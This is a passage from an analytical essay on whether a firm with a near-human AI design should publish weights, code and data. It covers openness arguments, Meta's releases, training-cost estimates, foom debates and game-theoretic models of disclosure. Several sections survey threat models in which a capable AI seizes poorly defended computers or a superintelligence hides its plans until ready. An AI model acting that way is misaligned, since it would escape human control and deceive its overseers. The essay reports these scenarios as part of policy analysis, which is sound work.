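A firm that also wanted outsiders to improve the training would have to publish more than weights. In *Public Intelligence*, a 2026 post on his blog argmin, the computer scientist Benjamin Recht argues for releasing code and training data too. He says machine learning advances fastest when anyone can rerun and modify published work. His example is ImageNet, a large set of labelled pictures used to test image recognition. In less than a year, high-quality ImageNet models went from something only Google could train to something people could build on a desktop computer. A firm with a near-human design might hope for similar savings, though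 its competitors would get them too.

A firm can lose this position quickly. Meta's Llama was one of the best-known open-weight families in 2023 and 2024, but Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Unveils New 'Open' AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) reports that Chinese developers have since come to dominate the open-weight market. Customers can change models fairly easily, because software that sends text to one model can usually send it to another. A near-human system would also make outside help less valuable, since it could write many of the tools itself.

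### Hiring researchers and learning from others

Researchers like to publish, partly because publications show other employers how good they are. Bostrom thought this motive was probably strongest among the most capable young researchers, who have the most to gain from being noticed, so a laboratory that wanted to hire them had a reason to avoid trade secrecy.

Sutskever gave recruitment as a reason for OpenAI's early openness, but Meta's recent hiring suggests that high pay can attract researchers too. In 2025 Meta recruited for a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, with offers that press reports put above $100 million in some cases, and the group's first model was closed. A laboratory can also let its researchers publish on other subjects while keeping its most valuable recipe secret, as Google DeepMind has tried to do by delaying "strategic" papers.

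Bostrom gives two further reasons why a firm might keep doing research even if it published everything. Doing original work teaches its staff to understand and use other people's discoveries, a skill economists call absorptive capacity. The discoverer also has a head start, because competitors need time to copy even a published idea. Before publishing, the firm could sign contracts for chips and data centres at prices that don't yet reflect the news, or invest in companies that will benefit.

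These reasons explain why openness would not end private research, but they give a firm with a finished design little reason to publish it. Its staff keep the skill they gained by making the discovery whether or not they share the result, and secrecy would only lengthen the firm's head start.

### Prizes for publishing

A prize can pay a firm for giving up a secret. ARC Prize is a contest based on visual puzzles that most people can solve but that were long very hard for AI systems. In 2024 and 2025, it paid prize money only to teams that published their solutions. The 2025 grand prize was $700,000 for a score of 85 percent within fixed limits on compute. This arrangement avoids Arrow's information paradox because the organisers can test an entry on hidden puzzles without first learning how it works.

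The condition has already put off one leading team. MindsAI had the highest score in 2024, at 55.5 percent, but chose not to publish, so the prize went to a team with 53.5 percent. That December, OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5 percent on a similar set of puzzles, using far more compute than the contest allowed, and OpenAI did not publish the method.

If a small team would rather keep its method than take the prize, a rich firm is unlikely to publish a near-human design for $700,000. The prize would have to match the profit the firm expected from secrecy, which could be many billions of dollars. A government could afford that, but every other government would get the design free.

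### Openness as a check on power

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, made the safety case for publishing the design in *Open Source AI* (2008). He notes that people rely on experts to act for them, as voters rely on legislators and shareholders on managers. Such experts may serve themselves instead, and the usual safeguard is to let the people they represent see what they are doing. Hibbard thinks the builders of a superhuman AI would in effect be acting for all of humanity, whether they wanted to or not, and that the stakes would create an intense temptation to abuse this position. He concludes that the public should be able to see the design.

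Hibbard also wanted as many people as possible to look for mistakes. He doubted that a design could come with a mathematical proof that it would stay friendly to people, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had hoped for, because an AI has to act in a physical world where nobody can prove what it will achieve. If someone did produce a proof, he thought publishing it would make other mathematicians more likely to find any errors. He was encouraged by his experience with Vis5D, a program he had released in 1989, because none of the trouble he feared from making it open had followed, though he called this evidence anecdotal.

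The argument about mistakes works best for ordinary software, where a programmer can read the code and see what it will do. The behaviour of a large neural network depends on billions of learned numbers that nobody can read that way. To find its mistakes, outside experts would need the design, the weights and enough compute to test the network.

Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, replied to *Should AI Be Open?*, the blog post that Hassabis had sent to Musk. The post warned that openness would help "Dr. Evil" and the careless "Dr. Amoral" as much as "Dr. Good". Hibbard asked how anyone could know that Dr. Good was good if he worked in secret. He pointed out that Volkswagen could lie about what its emissions software did because the code was a trade secret. He most feared AI that slipped persuasion into its conversations with customers, which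 he saw as a natural next step for ad-funded internet services. He hoped that strong public opinion would make the best developers refuse secret work, and he cited Google DeepMind's open publication as an encouraging sign. Google's later limits on publishing suggest that he was too optimistic.

Ben Goertzel, who led the open-source AI project OpenCog, answered the same worry four days later in *Transparent AGI* (2016), a post on his blog The Multiverse According to Ben. He admitted that any particular system might be safer with a well-chosen group than with the public, but he thought openness would change the kind of system people built. A large and varied community would notice risks and opportunities that a company with a product to sell would miss, and a careful group could always build its own version from the public code. He also expected a closed system to cause more public anger, and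 a military one to encourage an arms race.

Goertzel doubted that a company could keep such a secret anyway. He expected powerful AI to need years of gradual work on many connected parts, and staff would take knowledge with them when they changed jobs. He accepted that the case for secrecy would be better if a single fairly simple design gave anyone who knew it a dramatic advantage, provided one trusted the people who held it. Such a design is close to the cheap version of the reference case.

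Zuckerberg made a political version of the argument in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* (10 August 2026). He thinks superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability, will be safe if many people have it and can check one another. He argues that someone with the only superintelligent lawyer would win cases they deserved to lose, but that if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He applies the same reasoning to businesses and computer security. He describes "leading AI labs training powerful models and keeping them for themselves" as the most dangerous scenario. In an Axios interview, *Zuckerberg* (2026), he said he worried more about centralisation than about any of the specific risks other people were discussing.

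Hibbard did not expect this balance, because he thought early human-level systems would need so much computing power that only a few institutions could build them. He thought those institutions would then pull further ahead by spending the money their systems earned on more intelligence. He wanted openness so that the public could watch the few large systems that would shape people's lives.

### The hastiest holder

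The main objection is that publication lets the least careful holder of a design decide for everyone. Bostrom imagines that making a system safe takes six months of extra work after it is otherwise ready. A developer with a long lead could accept the delay, but if many teams have the same design, one that stops for six months may lose its lead to one that doesn't. A developer in a close race would also find it hard to choose a safe system if it ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

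The more teams that can use the design, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards. Suppose each team has a 5 percent chance of doing so, and the teams decide independently. With n teams, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 5 percent for one team, 23 percent for five and 64 percent for twenty. The 5 percent is only an illustration, but any fixed chance between 0 and 100 percent gives the same pattern.

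Supporters of openness dispute that this chance is fixed. Goertzel thinks openness would lead to better systems with less selfish goals, and Hibbard thinks public pressure would make secret and careless projects rarer. Both effects might take years, because communities and public opinion change slowly. They would do more for a design developed openly from the start than for one that a firm finished in private and then published all at once.

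Another reply is that one careless team can do only limited damage if the careful ones are stronger. In 2008 Hibbard expected democratic governments to win any race based on an open design, because they controlled far more technology than anyone else. Goertzel wrote in 2016 that large companies were already well ahead of secret government laboratories in AI, which weakens this reply. Hibbard's later version relies on governments finding secret projects by how much computing power they use and stopping them, so it works better for a design that takes a lot of computing power to train.

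Zuckerberg also expects defenders to have more computing power than criminals, and so to get more out of the same model. He points out that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used widely available open models to repair its systems after a recent attack. His argument is fairly convincing for software, where defenders can find and fix the same flaws attackers look for. It is less convincing for biological weapons, since a new vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a software update. Zuckerberg accepts that there are few precedents for judging this risk and says developers should change their strategy if harmful examples begin to appear, but that would be too late for a design already published.

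His essay also contains a strong argument against publishing. He writes that once AI systems can improve themselves, any laboratory that does not devote substantial computing power to this will fall behind. A self-improving system might learn to get a hundred times more intelligence from each unit of electricity, and so overtake everyone else combined with only a fraction of the world's computers. If he is right, publishing a near-human design would start many such attempts at about the same time, and each participant would have a reason to hurry. He proposes that companies committed to serving individuals build enough computing capacity to stay competitive but use most of it for people's own goals. Meta is one of the few companies that could afford to do this.

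Even a balance between many systems might not keep people safe. Bostrom notes that competition among early humans did little to protect the other human species that lived alongside them. He adds that AI systems copied from one template might all have the same flaw, and that open development could make this more likely because laboratories would use the same code. Zuckerberg wants several leading laboratories whose models have different values, but a firm that published one excellent design might reduce the variety of systems, as competitors dropped their own designs to copy it.

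*Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports a more basic objection from Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. He noted that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies, and asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable. If nobody can control such a system, giving more people a copy would not produce the balance that Zuckerberg expects.

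### What Meta has opened and what it has kept

Starting with Llama 2 in July 2023, Meta let most companies use its models commercially. The licence required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, so Meta's largest rivals could not build the model into their products without its consent. In July 2024 Meta released the weights of the largest Llama 3.1 model, its strongest at the time. Zuckerberg explained that Meta could afford this because its business did not depend on selling access to models.

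He had already said in the April 2024 interview that Meta would stop releasing models if their abilities changed in a way that made release irresponsible. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would bring new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source.

In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, its first model in a year, without publishing its weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break with Llama, which had a middling reception, and reported that Zuckerberg promised new open models in the Muse family.

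| Date | Weights Meta published | Model Meta kept closed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1, its strongest model | None stronger on sale |
| April 2026 | None | Muse Spark |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer, small enough for a personal computer | Muse Spark 1.2 |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open, a version of Muse Spark 1.2 | Muse Wonder |

Muse Glimmer came out on the same day as Zuckerberg's essay. Meta had distilled it from a larger closed model, so the public got some of the larger model's abilities but not its weights or recipe. Axios reported that Meta would also publish a version of Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks".

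There were reasons to doubt the promise. *Manifesto Destiny* (Frazier, 2026), an article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, recalled that Facebook had once let its users vote on some of its policies and later quietly ended the scheme. Meta kept this promise after a little over nine weeks, publishing Muse Spark Open on 15 October. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this was Muse Spark 1.2. The model has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time, and it can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Meta said it had given the model extra safety training because it was publishing the weights, and that the model had met the company's own thresholds for release.

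Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) reports that Meta kept its stronger Muse Wonder models available only through its own services. According to TRT Haber's *Meta yeni "açık ağırlıklı" yapay zeka modeli Muse Spark Open'ı tanıttı*, Meta released Muse Spark Open days after announcing a new closed model that it said could compete with the most advanced versions of ChatGPT and Claude.

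This fits what Zuckerberg wrote about competition in August. He said rivals copy new ideas within months, but even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable" because people want the most advanced model. A company that believes this would sell its best model while the lead lasted and publish it once something better was ready. By October, Meta had little to lose by publishing Muse Spark 1.2. Arab48 cites Meta's own test results, in which Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on a coding test and Kimi K3, which anyone could already download, scored 85. Muse Spark Open did better than Kimi K3 on a test of choosing and using tools.

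Meta also has more to gain from keeping a model closed than it did in 2024, because it now sells access to some of its models. DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code* describes an option where customers pay about a twelfth of the normal price for the text they send if they let Meta train future models on their prompts and the answers. Meta doesn't get this data from people who run a model on their own computers.

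Meta would hold back its strongest model whether it wanted to protect its lead or was concerned about safety, so the dates of its releases can't show which mattered more. Its open releases were mainly weights, with some supporting code. Safety alone doesn't easily explain why Meta became vaguer about its training data after the first Llama, since a list of an ordinary model's training sources would help a competitor much more than a criminal.

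Zuckerberg can keep Muse Wonder closed without contradicting most of his essay, which promises everyone free or affordable access to powerful AI but says only that Meta will release "some" open-source models. Meta could provide the equal access he describes while running the system on its own computers, where it could change or withdraw it. That would not satisfy Hibbard's argument, which requires that outsiders can see how the system works. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, supports open-source AI but told Chan and Ortutay that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta-designed systems.

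If Meta treated a near-human design as it has treated its recent models, it would first offer the system to the public through its own services. It might publish the weights once it had a stronger system to sell or once others had caught up, but nothing it has released since 2024 suggests it would publish the full recipe.

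## The argument that a cheap design changes the picture

Meta could publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 without creating many new rivals, partly because training a better model still takes enormous computing power. Several writers on AI safety have warned that this barrier may not exist for a near-human design. If such a system takes little compute to train, thousands of groups, rather than a handful of companies, could use a published design, and nobody could take it back from the careless ones.

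The argument has five steps:

1. Training a near-human system from the design takes little compute.
2. Anyone who has the design can therefore build the system, run it and improve it.
3. Money and chips no longer limit the number of builders.
4. The most reckless builder sets the level of risk for everyone, because the others can't make it wait until they have finished their safety work.
5. Governments can't solve the problem by restricting chips or watching large data centres, because a small and ordinary cluster is enough.

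The second step covers three costs. Building the system takes one training run, running it takes chips for as long as it works, and improving it takes many experiments, most of which fail. The fourth step also assumes that one group's mistake could do harm that everyone else combined could not contain.

### What the two versions would cost

Suppose a chip does 4×10¹⁴ useful floating-point operations per second, about 40 percent of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, and rents for $2 an hour. In an hour it does 4×10¹⁴ × 3,600 = 1.44×10¹⁸ operations. Dividing each version's training compute by that number gives the chip-hours that version needs.

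| | Cheap version | Costly version |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁴ FLOP | 5×10²⁶ FLOP |
| Chip-hours | 694,000 | 347 million |
| Cost at $2 per chip-hour | $1.4 million | $700 million |
| Time on 1,000 chips | 29 days | About 40 years |
| Time on 200,000 chips | 3.5 hours | 72 days |

The $700 million is higher than Epoch AI's estimate of $490 million for Grok 4, which took about the same amount of compute, because Epoch AI's figures imply that xAI got more useful work out of each chip. Better chips or lower rents would make both versions cheaper, but the expensive one would still cost 500 times as much.

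Thousands of organisations could afford $1.4 million, including universities, start-ups, ordinary companies and some criminal groups. They would also need competent engineers, though a full release would give them the code and the data recipe. A group that rented 1,000 chips could train the cheap version in a month.

How much the group could then use its system would depend on the running cost. If one copy needed one chip to work at about human speed, it would cost about $17,500 a year, and another $1.4 million would pay for 80 copies working around the clock for a year. If each copy needed ten chips, the same money would pay for eight copies.

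Improving the design would cost more. If one useful improvement takes 100 experiments, each a tenth the size of the full training run, the experiments would use as much compute as ten full runs. They would cost about $14 million for the cheap version and $7 billion for the costly one. The group with 1,000 chips would need more than nine months to finish the cheap version's experiments, while a firm with 200,000 chips would need a day and a half.

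Thousands of groups could therefore afford the cheap version, but the richest firms could still run far more copies and experiments. A firm with 200 times as many chips could run 200 times as many of either.

### Whether a few ideas could be enough

*Is this safe/prudent?*, an August 2003 post on Extropians, a mailing list about future technology, considered how complex the "seed" would have to be. The seed is the starting program that would improve itself into something far more capable. If it was simple, small groups could build it, and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would have an advantage but not a total one. If it was complex, amateurs were unlikely to succeed.

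The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about a related question in blog posts from late 2008, which Yudkowsky's institute later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI system improving itself very quickly. Hanson described an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its tools to make better tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and finally emerges able to dominate most industries. He asked what could persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working.

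Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext to a thousand professionals in 1968. Engelbart understood earlier than almost anyone that computer tools could help people build better tools. Yet his team did not become radically more productive, and it broke up after he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. He also expected competitors to stay close together because the best ideas leak and get copied, especially when competitors share standards.

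Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's list of factors that determine how far one competitor pulls ahead, but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. He thought this and the advantages gained from earlier wins explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not. Better software helped Engelbart's engineers but did not give them better brains, whereas an AI system that could rewrite itself would improve its own ability to make further improvements.

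Yudkowsky also pointed out that several competitors can use a good design at once unless patents prevent it, whereas an AI system that took over poorly defended computers on the internet could keep other systems off them. His side of the debate was mainly about one project pulling far ahead. If thousands of people can start from the same cheap design, this becomes an argument against publishing it, because any of them might pull ahead, and the first to do so might be the one who did the least testing.

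*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) defends a version of Yudkowsky's view that needs no self-improvement at first. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, doubts that today's large language models will ever become a general intelligence that can, for example, found a company and grow it into a large business without human help. He thinks they lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and make up for it with huge amounts of compute and engineering. He cites the human brain as evidence that a better method exists. The instructions for building it have to fit in a fairly small genome, and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, yet people used the same brain design to develop farming, science and rockets.

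Byrnes guesses that someone will eventually be able to train a human-level system from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card. He expects this to take a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. OpenAI trained GPT-4 that year, and a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute is about 2×10²² FLOP. On the assumptions used above, that much compute would cost roughly $28,000, a fiftieth of the price of the cheap version.

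He also thinks that very little research, perhaps zero to 30 person-years, would separate the first impressive results from a system far beyond human ability. Getting from one to the other could take two years, or much less. He contrasts his research estimate with *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast based on language models, in which the same step takes millions of person-years.

One objection is that if a method this powerful existed, someone would have found it already. Byrnes accepts that sudden breakthroughs are rare in fields with large profits at stake. He replies that people can overlook simple ideas for a long time, such as wheels on suitcases, and that a clear framework for reasoning about cause and effect took decades to arrive. He adds that billions of dollars have been spent trying to find out how the cortex works, without success, so the lack of a discovery is weak evidence that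 there is nothing to discover.

The brain is good evidence that general intelligence can run on little power, but weaker evidence about how much compute a chip would need. Byrnes says his compute estimate rests largely on his opinions about what the brain computes. New technologies also tend to be expensive and unreliable at first and become cheap later. A laboratory with a lot of compute might therefore reach near-human ability with an inefficient version of the new method before anyone could do so on a graphics card.

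Hibbard gave other reasons to doubt a sudden jump. He expected the first human-level AI to already use its computing resources fairly efficiently, which would leave less room for explosive improvement. He also argued that intelligence depends on knowledge as well as computing power, and that a system can gain knowledge only as fast as it can interact with the world. Finally, he noted that mammal brains vary ten-thousandfold in volume, but a signal still crosses the network in about 2.6 steps because neurons in larger brains have more connections. If AI works the same way, doubling the number of neurons would require more than twice the computing power.

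That last point conflicts with *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015), in which the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that researchers might need only a few basic principles, perhaps enough for an AI as clever as a cow. They might then reach human intelligence by raising the number of simulated neurons, and superintelligence by adding another zero to that number. Alexander was right that making networks larger would bring large gains. But each step up has taken much more compute, which is closer to what Hibbard expected.

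### The least careful builder

Sutskever was commenting on Alexander's post when he said that OpenAI should become less open. The post opens with a parable set in the 1920s, in which a group of rich and educated people fear that the first country with an atomic bomb will rule the world. Uranium is rare, so one country could control it all. Their physicists then discover a bomb that needs no uranium and that anyone can build from Model T engine parts, but a small mistake in assembly blows up half the planet. To prevent a monopoly, the group mails the instructions to every household in the world, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

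Uranium in the story plays the role that chips play for AI today. The instructions are useful to only a few governments as long as a bomb needs uranium, but without that limit they are useful to everyone, including people who don't read them carefully.

Like Bostrom, Alexander worried that publishing would eliminate the lead a careful developer needs for safety testing. He described the risk as "letting the most careless person in the world determine the speed of AI research".

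In a launch interview that Alexander quotes, OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman said that most people are good and that many AI systems would work together to stop the occasional bad actor. Alexander replied that this assumes owners can control their systems, and that if they can't, their good intentions make little difference. He thought the best chance of keeping a very capable system safe was to test it carefully while it was still weak, and that publishing would let somebody skip that stage.

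He accepted that openness made most sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control, because the main danger would then be a company or government with too much power. But he didn't find that danger very frightening. People had once feared Microsoft's control of computer software, but Apple and Google had overtaken it, and governments could break up a monopoly or regulate it. Hibbard doubted that regulation would work, because AI is so complex that companies could easily bend regulators to their own interests.

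Bostrom later made a similar point more generally in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white or grey, meaning helpful or mixed, but one may be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. One of his examples is a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of metal, some glass and an electric current. He argues that such a world would be in great danger because states can't reliably stop small groups from acting, there is no effective world government, and among billions of people a few would want to cause mass destruction.

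A cheap near-human design would be a black ball only if it let a small group cause damage on that scale. In Bostrom's example someone has to want to kill, whereas in Alexander's the disaster is an accident. A design that easily went wrong would be more dangerous than Bostrom's bomb in this respect, because careless people probably far outnumber people who want to kill.

If there were more groups, each one would also have to meet a much stricter safety standard. Five independent firms could each have up to about a 1 in 48 chance of causing a disaster, and the total chance of one would stay below 10 percent. To keep the total that low with 10,000 groups, each would have to stay below about 1 in 95,000. No regulator could check that 10,000 groups met that standard, especially if it didn't know who they were.

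The groups wouldn't really be independent, however, because they would share the published design's safety methods and flaws. The calculation also treats each disaster as irreversible, which may be wrong if the system stays on one group's rented chips, where the cloud provider can switch it off.

### Whether a few groups would build it first

Asya Bergal (2020) applied the idea to AGI in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, written for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. She described a situation in which a very large number of people could build unsafe AGI before anyone could build safe AGI, which she thought was especially likely if safe AGI was much harder to build. She also described a related case in which somebody builds safe AGI first, but it can't protect people from the unsafe systems that soon follow.

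Her reasons came from how AI research worked at the time. Large organisations made most of the progress, but smaller teams were close behind and could reproduce impressive results with far fewer resources. She doubted that the large organisations could keep their software secret from determined and well-funded thieves. Researchers expected one another to publish, and a laboratory that stopped publishing would find it harder to hire. She suggested that society might need to invest heavily in information security and secrecy.

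*OpenAI makes humanity less safe* raises a similar worry about publication. It points out that DeepMind and OpenAI had both put at least some resources into safety research, but that nobody could say the same of unknown groups that might use OpenAI's published results.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others have held back much more of their work since 2020, and they can still hire. But small teams still benefit from published methods, and compute has become cheaper for everyone as chips and training methods have improved.

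Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, replied to Bergal that a few groups would be able to build AGI before many could. This seems likely even for a cheap design. Someone has to discover it first, and if the first version is inefficient, only a few laboratories will be able to afford it. If unsafe AGI is as dangerous as Bergal feared, most of the danger would come while only a few firms had it, before thousands of groups did.

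Kokotajlo's reply puts more weight on what those few firms do. In the reference case, the discoverer is one of them, and publishing the design would increase the number of possible builders from a few to thousands. If the firm waits, it gains time for safety work, but only until someone else finds or steals the method.

Byrnes thinks deliberate delay could work only with excellent secrecy and with one group, or a group of partners, far enough ahead of the rest to use up its lead on careful testing. He expects this to gain months at best, and thinks progress would become even faster if others learned how the method worked. He is therefore also sceptical of a ban on closed AI, which he thinks would speed up progress and be hard to enforce against a small group with a few chips. Early systems would still have an advantage, because a system that gained more chips could use them to gain still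 more.

Byrnes also sees drawbacks to secrecy. Outsiders could not assess the risks, most safety researchers could not work on the system, and society could not prepare for it. Hibbard and Goertzel gave similar reasons for publishing. Byrnes answers that researchers should do much of the safety work in advance, and that they can study the brain now to learn what a brain-like AI might be like.

Hibbard's plan for governments to find secret projects by their use of computing power assumes that human-level systems need a lot of it, so the plan would be much weaker against a cheap design. It could work for the costly version, which would take a company with 1,000 chips 40 years to train. The cheap version would take the same company a month, and its chips would look much like those of many other cloud customers.

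If Byrnes's numbers are right, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train the system. He thinks governments would gain only a little from knowing where all the giant data centres are and what they are running. Laws that apply only above a training-compute threshold would have the same weakness.

### How the importance of compute changed the argument

In August 2026 Alexander added a note to *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that when he and other critics objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open, they did not yet know about compute, training or scaling, and assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak. In that case, he says, anyone with an open-weight model could be their own frontier laboratory. He finds that scarier than today's world, where people can use such a model but not improve on it.

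The essay is neutral on publishing weights. Alexander thinks that the best closed models have stayed about six months ahead of the best open-weight ones, so if an open model proved dangerous, the developers of stronger and safer systems would have some time to warn people and prepare. He also thinks waiting for a small disaster is better than spending political effort on a ban now, because governments do little about a threat until it has hurt someone, and then act quickly. He makes an exception for a superintelligent system that might try to take over, since it would hide its plans until it was ready, so there would be no small disaster to learn from.

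Alexander changed his view of what AI is like, but he did not say that his 2015 argument was wrong for an AI system that needs little compute. That argument would apply again to a full release of the cheap version. Anyone who downloaded it could train the system, change the recipe and train it again, which is close to the situation he had feared.

His case for waiting would also be weaker. It depends on someone having a stronger system for about six months and on governments being able to ban what has proved harmful. Many groups could be running a cheap near-human system within weeks of publication. A government could still ban the system after a first disaster but could not easily find everyone who had a copy.

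Evidence from the past decade supports the compute-heavy view for language models, but most of it comes from those models, so it is a much weaker guide to a method that nobody has discovered. Byrnes agrees that today's systems depend on compute and data, but expects the next kind of AI to work differently. The cheap version of the reference case would be less surprising than his scenario, because it requires only a large gain in training efficiency, not a new science of the brain.

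### What the richest firms would still have

A large firm would have much less to fear from small competitors than from other large firms. If it published the cheap version, a rival with 200,000 chips could train its own copy in an afternoon and start improving it the next day. By the time a small company finished training its copy a month later, the rival's improvements would probably have made it out of date. With the costly version, the rival would need 72 days for a single run, so the publisher would keep part of its lead even after publishing everything.

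A firm that published a cheap design would therefore lose its advantage over its strongest competitors almost at once, so secrecy would be worth more to it than with a costly design. A chipmaker might still gain from publishing, because millions of customers might want chips to run copies even if training took few. A small company with a cheap design would also have less reason to share it with a rich partner, because it could afford to train the system itself.

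Having more chips would protect a large firm's business better than it would protect the public. In most markets the firm with 200,000 copies should beat a group with 1,000, because it can serve more customers and improve its product faster. But a careless group could cause a disaster without winning a market, and the large firm's extra chips would do little to protect people from a biological weapon.

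The advantage might not last either, if Yudkowsky and Byrnes are right that a capable system could take over poorly defended computers. A system that started on 1,000 rented chips could then end up with many more. The large firms would have some protection if they had first used their own copies to find and fix the weaknesses in their software, and they would have had more time to do so if the design had stayed secret for longer.

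## How a firm's place in the race affects what it discloses

A firm that is far ahead risks its lead when it publishes, while one that is far behind may gain attention and outside help. If firms reason this way, laggards will open their work and leaders will keep theirs secret. The discoverer of a near-human design would probably be the new leader, so it would have a strong reason not to publish. Researchers have built several simple mathematical models of this choice, and the releases of 2025 and 2026 allow a rough check on them.

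### When opening pays in a race

Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, treat AI development as a race in which the winner takes everything. Each firm has a position d, which includes the progress it makes on its own. If it opens its work, it moves forward by δ, because outsiders fix its bugs and extend its model, and its reputation helps it recruit. Each rival also moves forward, by an amount Δ that can differ from rival to rival, because it can study and build on what the firm has released. So a firm's final position is:

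final position = d + δ (if it opens) + the Δ it receives from each rival that opens

Each firm wants to maximize its lead over its best rival, or minimize the gap if it is behind. It should therefore open-source its design only if its own gain, δ, is at least as large as the rise in the best rival's position. The release may change which firm is the best rival.

Suppose three firms, Alpha at 10, Beta at 9 and Gamma at 4, would each gain 1 by opening. The table shows what happens if one opens and the others stay closed.

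| Release | Alpha | Beta | Gamma | Result for the firm that opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9 | 4 | Alpha leads by 1; Gamma trails by 6 |
| Alpha opens a costly design | 11 | 9.5 | 4.2 | Alpha's lead grows to 1.5 |
| Alpha opens a cheap design | 11 | 11 | 12 | Alpha falls 1 behind |
| Gamma opens its model | 10.3 | 9.3 | 5 | Gamma's gap shrinks to 5.3 |

Opening the costly design would lift Beta by 0.5 and Gamma by only 0.2, because neither has enough chips to make much use of it. Alpha would gain more than its best rival, so it opens the design. Opening the cheap design would lift Beta by 2 and Gamma by 8. Gamma would overtake Beta, raising the best rival's position from 9 to 12. That rise is three times Alpha's own gain, so Alpha keeps the design secret. Opening Gamma's model would lift each of the other firms by 0.3, which is less than Gamma would gain, so Gamma opens it.

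These numbers are invented, and the result for the compute-heavy design depends on Beta being short of chips. A rival with 200,000 chips could train that design in 72 days, so its gain might well be more than 1. If so, Alpha would keep the compute-heavy design secret too.

A firm's own position doesn't affect its best choice, because the rule compares only its gain with its best rival's gain. Moving Alpha from 10 to 15 would change nothing. Mladenovic and colleagues expect laggards to be open because leaders usually have little to learn from them, which makes Δ small. But if Gamma discovered something that would lift Alpha by 3, Gamma should keep it secret despite being in last place.

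The paper also covers firms that can open part of their work, for example by publishing weights but not training data. Suppose a full release by Alpha would lift Beta by 0.5 and Gamma by 8, and a partial release would give each firm a proportional share of its gain. If Alpha had to release everything or nothing, it would release nothing, because a full release would put Gamma at 12. But if it released two-thirds, it would reach 10.67 and Beta and Gamma would both reach 9.33, so its lead would grow from 1 to 1.33. Any further release would shrink that lead, because Gamma would gain more than Alpha. A leader might therefore publish quite a lot, but stop before distant competitors become close ones.

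Mladenovic and colleagues measure the benefit to society by adding up every firm's progress. By that measure, Alpha's cheap design is the most valuable release in the table, adding 11 in total, but Alpha would not release it. The measure counts progress at careless and careful firms equally, so it can't show whether secrecy would be better for safety.

### What the model leaves out

The model has no customers or prices, so it can't represent a chipmaker that wants AI to be free, or a firm that would give up its technical lead for more profit. In the model, a rival's progress hurts Alpha only by reducing its lead, which leaves out the danger that an accident at Gamma could harm Alpha's staff and customers along with everyone else.

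In the model, a closed firm keeps its secrets perfectly. If rivals would steal or rediscover a design within a year anyway, publishing it today gives it to them at most a year sooner, so both the downside of publishing and the value of secrecy are smaller than the model implies.

Each firm also chooses only once, whereas real developers release one model after another and can reward a rival that shares or stop sharing with one that never does. They can also publish an old model once they have a better one, as Meta did with Muse Spark 1.2.

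Finally, the model assumes that what a rival learns from one release does not depend on what others have already published. This is unlikely, since competitors learn less from the second free model of a given quality than from the first. The model also assumes that firms know how much everyone would gain. The paper suggests a later version in which firms are uncertain about these gains and their public statements could influence what others do.

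### When openness helps a seller

In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) consider a developer that shares revenue from its model with a second company, which adapts the model for a particular field. The developer chooses an openness level from 0, meaning no release, to 1, meaning everything is public and free of restrictions. More openness makes the model cheaper to adapt and earns the developer some reputation, but the developer gives up more of its fees.

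In their equations, the second company's best improvement does not depend on how good the model was to begin with. If running costs are a tenth of revenue, as in the main results, the improvement is at most 0.45 units of performance. That would more than double the performance of a model that starts at 0.4, but add only 9 percent to one that starts at 5. A developer can therefore gain a lot by partly opening a weak model, but with a strong one it would give up fees on the whole system for a small improvement. Qiu and colleagues find that developers increasingly prefer to stay closed as their models get better, even when openness would greatly improve their reputation.

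This result implies that a firm with a near-human system would have a reason to keep it closed even if it had no fear of anyone catching up. Qiu and colleagues find a similar pattern in real releases, where better models had more closed components. But firms may have closed those components for other reasons, such as worry about competitors or misuse.

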